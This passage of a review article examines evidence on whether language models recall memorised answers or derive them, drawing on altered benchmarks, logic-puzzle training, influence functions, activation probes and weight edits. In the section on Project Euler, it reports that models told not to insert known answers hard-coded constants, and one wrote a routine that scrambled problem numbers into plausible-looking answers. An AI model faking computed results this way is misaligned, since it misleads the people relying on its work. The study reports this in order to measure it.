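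People also find questions harder when "none of the above" is the right answer. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an education study in which students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% on such questions. In the paper's own test of 28 models, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. The comparison is loose because the exams were different, but the students and both models lost roughly 30% of their original scores. The second premise therefore looks false for this kind of alteration.

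Tam and colleagues also trained a small Llama 3 model on questions of this type. Its score rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was correct, and hardly changed on ordinary questions. But its score fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when "none of the above" was a wrong option, so the model had partly just learned to choose that option more often. Much of the original fall was therefore probably due to a tendency to avoid the option.

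Some altered questions are also faulty. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* describes a medical version of the test in which a clinical expert reviewed 100 altered questions and found that only 68 had "none of the other answers" as their one correct answer. Sánchez Salido and colleagues altered more than 13,000 MMLU questions automatically, after filtering out those whose format did not suit the change. Some of their models' errors may therefore have been reasonable answers to faulty questions.

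Deeper alterations raise the same worry about difficulty. Huang and colleagues had people rewrite competition problems for MATH-Perturb, a 2025 benchmark. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *REVERSEMATH* that rewriting by hand can change a problem's structure as well as its answer. A model may then fail because the old method no longer works, which would show that it applied a familiar method too readily but not that it had stored the answer.

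### Whether the wrong answers come from memory

If a model fails an altered problem because it recalled the original, its wrong answers should often match the original's answer. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) makes such errors easy to spot by taking simple calculations from GSM8K and changing the rules of arithmetic in nine ways. One rule adds a constant to every result, so with a constant of 5, 123 + 10 comes to 138. Another reverses the digits of every number, including the result, so the same sum becomes 321 + 1 = 322 and the answer is 223. Under either rule, a model that answers 133 has ignored the change.

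One version of the test states the rule in words, and the other requires the model to work it out from examples. About 20% of the questions have the same answer under the new rule as under ordinary arithmetic, so a model that ignores the new rule still scores about 20%.

When O'Brien and colleagues stated the rule without examples, GPT-5 scored 83.7% and Qwen2.5 72B scored 81.7%. Given 512 examples instead of the rule, GPT-5 scored 87.2% and Qwen only 51.1%. With few examples, Qwen often gave the ordinary answer. It did so less often as the number of examples grew, but made new mistakes while trying to apply the rule. For the rules that swap or reverse digits, it kept reverting to ordinary arithmetic even with 512 examples.

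Extra training in mathematics seemed to make this worse. With 64 examples, a general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 34.7%, while the version specialised for mathematics scored 20.4%, about what it would get by ignoring the rules.

A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic isn't necessarily recalling an answer. If it gives 133 for 123 + 10 under an altered rule, it may have stored that sum, or it may have worked it out by the usual procedure, which is the wrong rule for the problem. MATHEMAGIC shows how strongly a habit can persist, but its results don't distinguish a stored answer from a habitual method. It also has no human scores, and most of its rules add a step, so the altered sums are probably harder.

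Zhao and colleagues measured repeated answers more directly. They reversed mathematics problems by hiding one of the numbers, stating the original answer, and asking for the hidden number. Across 20 models, the share of responses that repeated the original answer ranged from 0.2% to 2.9% on problems that read naturally. The share was generally higher for older collections of problems, which is consistent with recall because models have had more chance to train on them.

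In one case the correct answer was −1 and the original problem's answer was 20. The model calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet can't be negative, and then wrote a false equation to arrive at 20. This looks like a remembered answer overriding a correct calculation. But the reversed problem states the original's answer, so the model could have copied 20 from the question. Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorisation suggestive. The low rates also mean that most wrong answers to these problems differed from the original's answer, which weakens the third premise for this kind of test.

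### Correct answers without a calculation

Another way to look for recall is to compare famous problems with obscure ones. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (September 2026), Adikari and Herath used Project Euler, a website of numbered mathematical programming problems, each with a single numerical answer. People discuss the early problems widely online and the later ones much less.

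Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were asked to write a program for each of 992 problems and told not to insert known answers. Each model worked under several combinations of coding tool and prompt. Of the 7,593 programs, 38.4% did not calculate the value they returned. Under one prompt, GPT-5.4 mini wrote a routine that scrambled the problem number into a plausible-looking answer. It used the routine for 792 problems and got every one wrong.

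In 1,843 programs, the answer was just a number written directly into the code. These numbers matched the published answers 44.3% of the time for problems 1 to 100, but 0.1% of the time from problem 401 onwards. Guessing could not produce so high a match rate with long numbers on the early problems, and Adikari and Herath conclude that the models recalled those answers.

That is probably right for many of the matches, but the early problems are easier as well as more famous. The first asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 or 5 below 1,000, which a person can work out on paper with a formula. A model could also calculate the sum without showing its working and write the result as a constant. Adikari and Herath did not alter any problems, for example by changing 1,000 to 1,100 in the first, so they could not tell whether a model had recalled an answer or calculated it.

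The result also varied by model. Of the 92 constants that matched, 81 came from Gemini Flash 3 and GPT-5.4 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 725 constants, and only 11 were right. All three are cheaper models, and the researchers ran each setup once, so the exact percentages could easily change in a repeat. The sharp fall from famous problems to obscure ones is much less likely to be due to chance.

### Whether the model assumed a misprint

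A model might also fail an altered problem because it reasonably supposes that the writer meant something else. The best-known case is a second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic*, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looked relevant but had no effect on the answer. The paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 65%. But people don't usually put numbers into a word problem for no reason, and a careful student might also try to use them.

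*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the questions with added clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. It accepted a clause saying that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls, but rejected one that gave last month's price for an item alongside the current one.

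On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original experiment. On the 117 clean questions they fell by no more than two points, which could be chance. The sample is small, and a second model that judged the clauses would have kept 36% of them instead of 12%. The filter may also remove the hardest fair questions, because a language model might label a clause "ambiguous" when it is the sort that confuses language models. Still, scores stayed about the same with either model's selection, and the original falls now look like weak evidence against reasoning in current models.

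Errors on problems with an added irrelevant clause are not good evidence that a model has stored the answers. The clause leaves the correct answer unchanged, so a model that had stored the answer could still give it. The errors suggest that models tried to use the new information.

The altered riddles are open to a similar complaint. In one original, a boat is full of people but there isn't a single person on board, because they are all married. The altered version says there is more than one person on board and asks how that is possible. The expected answer is that the boat is full of people. Hardly anyone would ask this seriously, and a model that knows the original might well suspect a misprint. The researchers consider a related defence, that questions in this style nearly always have a trick, and reply that the models still failed to check whether this one did.

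If a model treated the altered wording as a misprint, we might judge its answer more kindly, but the answer would still have come from memory, because the model has to recognise a famous riddle to treat the question as a garbled version of it. Testers could check how often this happens by telling the model that the wording is deliberate. In MATHEMAGIC, where the prompt can state the new rule, GPT-5 still got about 16% of the questions wrong when it was given the rule but no examples, and those errors can't be explained by the model assuming a misprint.

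## Evidence that models also derive answers

Models fail some altered problems but solve many others, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the altered riddles. A stored answer to the original problem cannot explain these successes, though a few might still come from luck or from training on similar problems. The evidence is stronger in studies where the researchers supplied the training examples themselves or asked questions with no published answer.

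### Knights and Knaves

Xie and colleagues trained models on Knights and Knaves logic puzzles, in which each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which, and changing a few words can reverse the answer. Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "At least one of us is a knave". If Ben were a knave, his statement would be true, which is impossible, so Ben is a knight and Ava is a knave. If Ben instead says "We are both knaves", he must be a knave, because a knight couldn't say that. His statement is therefore false, so Ava is a knight.

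A program generates the puzzles. It gives each person a random statement, either a claim that somebody is lying or telling the truth, or such claims joined by words like "and", "or" and "if". It then tries every assignment of knights and knaves (256 for eight people) and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one fits.

The program alters a puzzle by replacing one person's statement, or one claim within it, and then checks that the solution has changed. The new puzzle has the same number of people and the same kinds of statement, so it should be about as hard as the original. Most of the altered problems in the previous section lacked either this check or this match in difficulty.

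Xie and colleagues call their memorisation score LiMem:

LiMem = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after alteration) / all puzzles

If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 500 of those after they are altered, its score is (900 − 500) / 1,000 = 0.4. A low score is evidence that the model derives its answers only if its accuracy is high, because a model that solves nothing also scores 0.

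They fine-tuned two models from 2024, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size from two people to eight. Some training sets gave only the solutions and others included worked steps. GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its three-person and five-person training puzzles. On the eight-person training puzzles, LiMem reached about 0.5, so the models solved many puzzles that they could not solve in altered form.

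LiMem also counts failures that have little to do with stored answers. One variant of the puzzle redefines knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers. The models got almost none of these right, and Llama3-8B's LiMem score was about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that models associate knights with honesty. A model that ignored the new definition could reason correctly from the usual one and still give the wrong answer.

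### Why transfer improved as memorisation grew

Xie and colleagues also tested each model on puzzle sizes it had not trained on. Training on one size generally improved accuracy on the others, even when the training examples gave only solutions. In the largest experiment, training on the solutions to 10,000 eight-person puzzles raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on new eight-person puzzles from almost zero to 52%. Random guessing would succeed about once in 256 attempts. After the same kind of training, Llama3-8B solved 87% of three-person puzzles.

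LiMem rose during training too. The score depends on both how many puzzles a model solves and what share of those it fails after alteration, so it can rise even when a larger share of solutions survives. In an invented example, a model early in training solves 300 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 100 of them after alteration. Its score is 0.2, and a third of its solutions have survived. Later it solves 900 and still solves 500 of them after alteration. Its score has doubled to 0.4, but 56% of its solutions now survive. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in Llama3-8B.

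Memorisation and reasoning can grow together because training rewards both stored answers and working methods. A partial method helps with many puzzles at once, and stored answers can cover those it gets wrong. LiMem, the memorisation score, was higher on larger puzzles, which fits this explanation, though Xie and colleagues say it is still unclear how the reasoning ability develops.

Stored solutions to eight-person puzzles cannot produce correct answers to three-person ones, so recall of the training answers cannot fully explain the transfer results. But these results don't establish that the models learned a complete method. A model that solves 52% of new puzzles may have learned shortcuts that work only on some of them, a possibility Xie and colleagues raise.

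### Training on wrong answers

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues made recall useless by making every solution in the training data wrong. For each puzzle, they picked at least one person at random and swapped that person's identity in the solution. Llama3-8B still got better at new puzzles.

They attribute the improvement to the model learning from the identities that were still correct. But there weren't many of these. If the number of swaps in a five-person puzzle is equally likely to be anything from one to five, three of the five identities are wrong on average. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at giving a complete answer in the expected form, since an answer counted as correct only if it identified everybody.

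The result also did not hold for the stronger model. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when it was trained on five-person puzzles whose solutions were all wrong, and it got worse at smaller puzzles. It improved when no more than half of the solutions were wrong. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence of derivation than the transfer results, although it rules out recall as the source of Llama3-8B's improvement.

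Worked solutions with faulty steps were less harmful. GPT-4o-mini still improved when the steps in every worked solution were shuffled, but it learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than with correct steps. It may have learned mainly from the final answers, which were correct.

### Which puzzles the models had memorised

To predict which puzzles a model recalls and which it derives, Xie and colleagues labelled each training puzzle that a model had solved as memorised if the model failed an altered version and as reasoned if it passed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the words and lengths of the question, a worked solution and the model's response.

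The classifier's AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen memorised puzzle a higher memorisation score than a randomly chosen reasoned one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On three-person puzzles with one changed claim, the AUC was 0.63 for both models when they were trained on solutions alone, and 0.79 for GPT-4o-mini when it was trained on worked steps. A classifier that used Llama3-8B's internal activations reached 0.70.

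An AUC of 0.63 means that the classifier puts 37 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. Labelling errors may partly explain this, since a slip on the altered version counts as memorisation and a guess has a one-in-eight chance of solving a three-person puzzle. The classifiers do better than chance, so the two groups of puzzles differ systematically, but the classifiers are too unreliable to judge a single answer.

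### Documents about invented people and places

Unlike logic puzzles, many real questions involve facts about the world, so a model may have a memorised answer that competes with the one in the text it is given. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues tested this in *MemoReason* (September 2026), using the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota. They wrote 12 questions for each introduction, 1,200 in all, and gave nine models each question along with the relevant introduction.

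They then made ten invented versions of every document by replacing the names, numbers and dates, following rules that kept each version coherent. Events had to stay in the same order, and if nine injured people and five dead made up 14 casualties in the original, the new numbers also had to add up. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, changing almost half of the question-answer pairs. In one invented document, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and forms its government in 1949. When asked how many years passed between the two events, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct answered nine, while OLMo-3-7B-Think, which writes a chain of thought first, correctly answered 11.

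All nine models scored lower on the invented documents, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points overall. The largest drop on any one type of question was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on questions that needed inference but no arithmetic or dates. Across all the reasoning questions whose answers changed with the details, the models' scores fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

These falls have two possible explanations. A model might recall the real-world answer and give it even though the document now contradicts it, or familiar content might make the work easier, just as knowing the history of the Apollo programme makes an article about it easier to follow. Tighidet and colleagues found that wrong answers rarely matched the real-world ones, reporting rates of 1.0% to 3.2% on the reasoning questions, whereas matches should have been common if the models were recalling answers.

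Those rates look lower than a plain share of the errors would, because they are averages over all questions, with a zero for each question that a model never got wrong. A strong model therefore gets a low rate partly by making few errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 325 errors on the 3,000 invented reasoning questions with changed answers, and its rate was 2.0%. Across the 300 original questions, that is equivalent to six on which every error matched the real-world answer. Each original question had ten versions, so at most 60 errors, or 18% of Claude's total, could have matched. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 5% for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which made 1,634 errors. Even for Claude, then, at least four in five errors were something other than the real-world answer.

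The invented names might also have hidden some recall, because a made-up space programme gives a model no cue to recall Apollo. To check this, Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and changed only the numbers and dates. The rates of matching errors stayed low for the four models they tested, at 2.0% to 3.2%.

Help from familiar content therefore better explains most of the fall, though its mechanism is unknown. In OLMo-3-7B-Think, the fall was not larger for documents with more common names, as it might have been if frequent exposure were what helped. More thinking did not remove the gap in GPT-OSS-20B, which was 3.1 points at the lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 at the highest, a difference that could be due to chance.

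The study's firmest finding is that the models didn't need stored answers. Claude got about 89% of those 3,000 questions right, and the answers depended on details that the researchers had made up. The study doesn't show how the models answered questions about the real documents, because recall and derivation lead to the same answer when a document agrees with what a model has stored.

### Geometry problems with new numbers

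In *GeoLaux*, Fu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) made a similar check on geometry problems from Chinese high-school entrance exams. They took 159 calculation problems with solutions of up to eight steps, had Gemini 3 Pro change the numbers, and checked the results by hand. The questions and the geometric relationships in the diagrams stayed the same. In one problem, doubling the given lengths changed the answer from 3 + √2 to 6 + 2√2.

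The five models tested did about as well as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.6% of the shorter problems correctly in both versions and went from 95.4% to 94.4% on the longer ones. GPT-4.1 improved on the longer problems, from 31.6% to 36.8%. The models gave the original problem's answer between 0% and 2.5% of the time, which is four problems at most. Fu and colleagues think these were probably ordinary mistakes.

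With so few problems, the test could easily miss a fall of two or three points, but it does rule out that the models' original scores came mostly from stored answers. However, the models may not have had many answers to recall. When Fu and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce the wording of these problems and solutions, they found almost no overlap. So the result shows that models can derive answers to school geometry problems, but it is little evidence of what they do with problems they have memorised.

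Not every correct answer came from a sound derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right result on 91.2% of the full collection of 2,186 problems, but only 77.8% of its solutions had no faulty step. Some of that difference comes from proof questions, which state the conclusion in advance. Models sometimes invented steps to reach it.

### Unpublished physics calculations

A familiar method still works on a school problem after its numbers are changed, but research problems require more. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) reports how five AI systems did on 50 theoretical physics problems whose answers nobody had published. Specialists wrote the problems, often by changing the conditions of a calculation in one of their own papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

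One of them requires calculating the Page time, a turning point in the theory of how black holes release information, in a model with four spacetime dimensions. A published paper covers the five-dimensional case. To solve the new problem, a physicist has to adapt the paper's equations, write a program to solve them numerically, and take special care at the endpoints, where the equations break down. This took one of the paper's authors about a day.

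OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web and run code. Without the web it got 46, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in both conditions. Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once per condition, so a difference of three problems may be due to chance. The one problem that no system solved was to find an equation that would produce a given curve.

Some of the specialists had used AI tools while working out their solutions, so a few answers could have leaked into training data. The strongest evidence that Astra derived answers comes from several that Chandra and colleagues at first marked wrong. They then found that the specialists' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra was right. Nobody had written down the correct answers to those problems, so Astra must have derived them rather than recalled them, partly by writing and running programs, as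 a physicist would.

Recall still played a large part. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the research literature, and the systems solved most of them without being able to look anything up. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of that literature. A correct answer to one of these problems therefore combines recalled formulas with a new calculation.

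Weaker systems more often made mistakes when combining the two. On the Page time problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them. This resembles the errors on altered riddles, but both models had web access and may have copied the formulas from the paper. Opus made a similar mistake on another problem, using the starting values from a published paper instead of the ones specified in the question. It did this only when it had web access.

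### Both routes in one task

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) found signs of both recall and derivation in a task simple enough to tell them apart. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B to decode words written in a shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW.

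A model that derives the answer with some chance of error at each step should do worse as the number of steps grows. A shift of n can be undone by moving each letter n places back or 26 − n places forward, so the number of steps is the smaller of the two. A shift of 25, for example, takes only one step forward. A shift of 13 takes the most steps, so it should be the hardest for such a model. A model that relies on memory should instead do best on a shift of 13, because it is by far the most common on the web, where people use it to hide puzzle solutions and spoilers.

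Both patterns appeared. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, but it jumped at 13. In a statistical model, the number of places, how common each shift is and how probable the decoded word is all helped predict accuracy. The table gives GPT-4's results for two of the shifts, with 100 items in each row.

| Items | Correct answers | Correct answers after a wrong step |
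|---|---|---|
| Common words, shift of 4 | 53 | 34 |
| Common words, shift of 13 | 70 | 55 |
| Nonsense strings, shift of 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Nonsense strings, shift of 13 | 26 | 19 |

GPT-4 wrote out its decoding letter by letter, and the last column counts the times it got at least one letter wrong but still gave the correct word. For common words, it could have guessed the ending, turning STAZ into STAY. Such guessing is much less plausible for strings such as "xcbrouw", where GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps 19 times with a shift of 13 but only once with a shift of 4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for the common shift of 13, the model could reach an answer in two ways, through its written steps or directly from the coded text.

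On the second path, GPT-4 probably took the letter pairs it had learned for a shift of 13 and applied them to new strings, which counts as derivation even though it recalled the pairs. It can't have recalled whole answers, because the nonsense strings are very unlikely to appear in the training data alongside their coded forms. Accuracy in these models recovered as the shift approached 25, which rules out recall alone, and the jump at 13 rules out reliable step-by-step work.

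GPT-4 also seems to have needed to write out the letters. When the prompt told it to go through the same steps but print an asterisk in place of each letter, it did no better than with no steps. With written steps, it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could follow the procedure. These are old models, and newer ones can do more without writing anything down.

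### Training documents that show a method

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) searched the training data of two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, for the source of any procedures the models use to derive answers. They compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 simple mathematics questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line and linear equations.

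The researchers used influence functions to estimate, from the trained model, how much a little extra weight on each document in training would have raised or lowered the probability of the model's response. Retraining the models without each document in turn would have taken far too much computation. They made these estimates for a sample of 5 million documents and ranked the documents for each question.

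The answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For mathematics questions it almost never did, even when it was present elsewhere in the sample. The influential documents for these questions often showed a method, such as a formula or code for finding a slope. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas the influential documents mostly differed from one factual question to another.

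That is what one would expect if the models had learned a general method for finding slopes, and it counts against the idea that they pieced together solutions from documents containing the same problem. They could still have recalled an occasional answer. Ruis and colleagues could examine only a small part of the training data, and their technique relies on several approximations. They also measured influence on the whole response, including the written steps, so a document that affected only the final number would have had little weight. The questions were also easy, chosen from tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

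*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests the idea by training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, code or mathematics. The early training improved what the models learned later, in several subjects and at several model sizes. The abstract data contained no facts or answers to recall, so the models presumably carried over something more like a skill.

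## Signals inside the model that separate recall from derivation

Ruis and colleagues searched the training data for the source of a model's methods. Other researchers look inside the trained model for activity that differs between recall and derivation. A reliable signal of this kind would let researchers find out how a model had answered a question without altering the question.

### Activations, layers and probes

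A model turns each token of a question into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every prompt. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network transforms the numbers for one token at a time. Both add their results to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the list has 1,024 numbers per token, and 28 layers add to it.

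We can picture a list of 1,024 activations as a point in a space with 1,024 dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular way of changing all the numbers together. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what information the activations contain. Most probes are linear, meaning they measure how far a point lies along one direction and compare the result with a threshold. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that a single direction approximates some of a model's features well, but almost certainly not all of them.

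A successful probe shows only a correlation, because activations can carry information that has no effect on the answer. For example, *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a probe applied after the first written step can predict whether the model's reasoning will go wrong, with an AUC of 0.79. The paper describes this signal as diagnostic, not causal. To show that a signal affects the answer, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes. They also need to check that a random change of the same size has less effect.

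### The claim that one direction governs the balance

In 2025, Hong and colleagues proposed that a single direction in the residual stream controls the balance between reasoning and memorisation. To find it, they gave models two sets of questions, one that mostly needed reasoning and one that mostly needed memory. The reasoning set included school mathematics problems in several languages, and the memory set included factual questions and Chinese humanities exams. GPT-4o divided a third source, the exam collection MMLU-Pro, by rating how much reasoning each question needed on a scale from 0 to 1. At each layer, they then calculated:

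r = (average of h over the reasoning questions) − (average of h over the memory questions)

Here h is the residual stream at the last token of the question, just before the model starts its answer. The direction r separated the two sets in all four models tested: Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Questions that GPT-4o rated higher also tended to lie further along r, with a rank correlation of 0.84 for Llama and 0.75 for Mistral (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). Programming problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary.

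To test whether the direction affects answers, Hong and colleagues replaced the activations h with h + αr while the models were running. Here α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes towards memory. Subtracting the part of h that lies along r can also remove the direction. Suppose, for illustration, that activations have two numbers instead of thousands, and that the reasoning questions average (4, 2) and the memory questions average (1, 2). The difference, r, is then (3, 0). For a question at (2, 5), adding half of r gives (3.5, 5), and removing the direction gives (0, 5).

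The researchers pushed the models towards reasoning on reasoning questions and towards memory on memory questions, after tuning the strength of the push on separate validation questions. Across the four base models and six question sets, accuracy rose by between 0 and 15.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 2 went from 29.2% to 44.7%. Outside MMLU-Pro, no gain was larger than 6.1 points and most were below three.

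This is causal evidence that the direction affects performance, but what it controls is less clear. The main results don't compare these pushes with random ones of the same size. Opposite pushes helped the two types of question, which would be surprising if any disturbance could improve performance. But pushing a base model's activations towards those typical of mathematics problems might only make it treat the prompt more like a mathematics problem, whether it then recalled or derived the answer.

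Hong and colleagues also selected 184 questions that Llama 3 had answered wrongly and whose position along r disagreed with GPT-4o's rating. Moving them to the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21%, though accuracy could not have fallen because all 184 answers were wrong to begin with. One question was how fast a sound wave travels if its frequency is four times as high. The model first worked out that the wavelength would be a quarter as long and wrongly concluded that the speed would also fall to a quarter. After a push towards memory, it correctly answered that the speed of sound does not depend on frequency.

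The closest result to a test of whether models recall or derive their answers came from comparing GSM8K questions with their GSM-Symbolic versions, which have new names and numbers. Pushing the models away from reasoning reduced accuracy more on the new versions, as expected if the models partly recalled answers to the published questions. However, Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions also contain larger numbers, so accuracy may have fallen more there because the arithmetic was harder.

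### Why the type of question is not the route

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the single-direction claim on Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. At first, question length alone identified the question type 96.5% of the time, because the mathematics problems were longer. Nabi therefore matched the two groups for length and compared several classifiers.

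| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Position along one direction, at the best layer | 99.75% |
| All 1,024 activations, at the best layer | 99.75% |
| Word frequencies in the question | 96.0% |
| Length of the question | 64.8% |
| Activations, with the labels shuffled at random | 48.8% |

One direction separated the question types as well as the full list of activations did, which supports Hong and colleagues' claim as it applies to question types. But word counts alone, with no language model, came within four points of that result. Mathematics problems and trivia questions use different words, and activations reflect that difference too. Nabi claims only to have separated two groups of tasks, and notes that a model may answer a factual question partly by reasoning.

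Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, had the same problem with three types of reasoning. Their probe on Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive questions with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset. When they removed information about the dataset, number of answer options and response length, accuracy fell to chance. This was partly inevitable, because removing information about the dataset also removed information about the reasoning type. Their intervention is more informative. They pushed activations from one type of reasoning towards another and compared the effect with that of 20 random pushes of equal size. The targeted push did not do significantly better than the random ones (p = 0.286, which by their formula means that five of the 20 did at least as well). This doesn't refute Hong and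 colleagues, who studied a different distinction, but it shows why the comparison with random pushes matters.

Even a perfect classifier of question types would not detect whether a model recalled or derived its answer, because that depends on the model as well as the question. A rater would probably say that finding the number of zeros at the end of 100! needs reasoning, but one model may have stored the answer, 24, while another derives it. Hong et al. and Nabi also took their activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

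Detecting whether a model recalled or derived an answer requires labels based on the model's own behaviour, like the ones Xie and colleagues used for Knights and Knaves puzzles. Their classifiers were far less accurate than Nabi's.

### Whether the direction survives training

Nabi also compared the base model with a public version that someone else had trained by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The cosine between the old and new directions would be 1 if the direction had not changed and 0 if the two were at right angles. It averaged 0.45 across layers, or about 63 degrees, and was lowest in the middle layers, at 0.17. A direction recalculated from the trained model still identified question types with 99.5% accuracy, so the information had survived, but mostly along a different direction.

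Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, trained two larger Qwen3 models by reinforcement learning and found that the direction barely rotated. By the end of training it had turned 5.75 degrees in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in the 4-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the original direction classified questions about as well after training (92.4%) as before (92.6%).

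Both results could be right. Xia and colleagues penalised their models for drifting from the original and used only the final layer, whereas Nabi averaged over all 28 layers and had no control over the training. The public version may also have differed from Nabi's base model in ways unrelated to reinforcement learning. In either case, anyone using such a direction on a retrained model has to measure it again.

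Xia and colleagues also used the direction during training, giving extra reward to varied responses on its reasoning side and less to responses on its memory side. The larger model's accuracy on the 2025 AIME reached 18.3%, compared with 10.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell when they left out any part of the method. They didn't try replacing the direction with a random one, so the results don't show that the gain came from encouraging derivation.

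### Removing weights with low curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues edited a model's weights instead of its activations. Their main experiments used OLMo 2 7B. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and its curvature measures how sharply it bends upwards when the weights change slightly in a given direction. For one memorised passage, certain small changes raise the loss steeply, because the model has to produce exactly the right tokens. Different passages are sensitive to different changes, so each change has little effect on the loss averaged over a large sample of text, and the average curvature in that direction is low. Weights that help with many kinds of text affect the loss more consistently, so their average curvature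 stays high. Merullo and colleagues therefore expected that removing the low-curvature components of the weights would damage recall of memorised text most.

Their method has five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model. For each weight matrix, record the activations that go in and the gradients that come back, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes in the matrix's output.
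2. Find the main patterns of variation in the activations and in the gradients, and measure the size of each.
3. Rewrite the matrix as a sum of components, each of which pairs one activation pattern with one gradient pattern. Multiply the sizes of the two patterns to estimate the component's curvature.
4. Rank the components and keep those with the highest curvature until they make up 60% of the total. Set the rest to zero.
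5. Rebuild the matrix and test the edited model.

If a matrix had only four components, with curvatures of 50, 30, 15 and 5, the first would account for 50% of the total and the first two for 80%, so the method would keep two. Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these settings by trial and error, to suppress memorised text without doing much other harm to the model. The ranges below cover the different tests in each group.

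| Task | Share of original accuracy that survived |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% |
| Word-for-word recitation of memorised text | 3–16% |

Merullo and colleagues changed the weights and performance changed as a result, so the experiment provides causal evidence. The collapse in recitation is not surprising, because they tuned the edit to produce it. Models did much better on factual questions when they could read the answer in a supplied text than when they had to recall it, which suggests that the edit damaged stored facts more than the ability to understand a question. Accuracy also fell most on rare facts. It fell by 78% of its original value on questions about companies' chief executives, but hardly changed on questions about countries'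 largest cities.

Mathematics is harder to classify as recall or derivation. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The model wrote the same steps before and after the edit, correctly reaching the sum 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260 and the edited one answered 220, so the edit preserved the plan for solving the problem but disrupted the final addition.

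The model may have memorised many small sums, in which case the edit removed stored answers. Or it may calculate them with precise machinery, which would also have low average curvature because only a small share of texts require it. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so low curvature is not a reliable sign of recall. The edit also affects the whole model at once, so it can't show whether the model recalled or calculated any single answer.

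### Separate layers and attention heads

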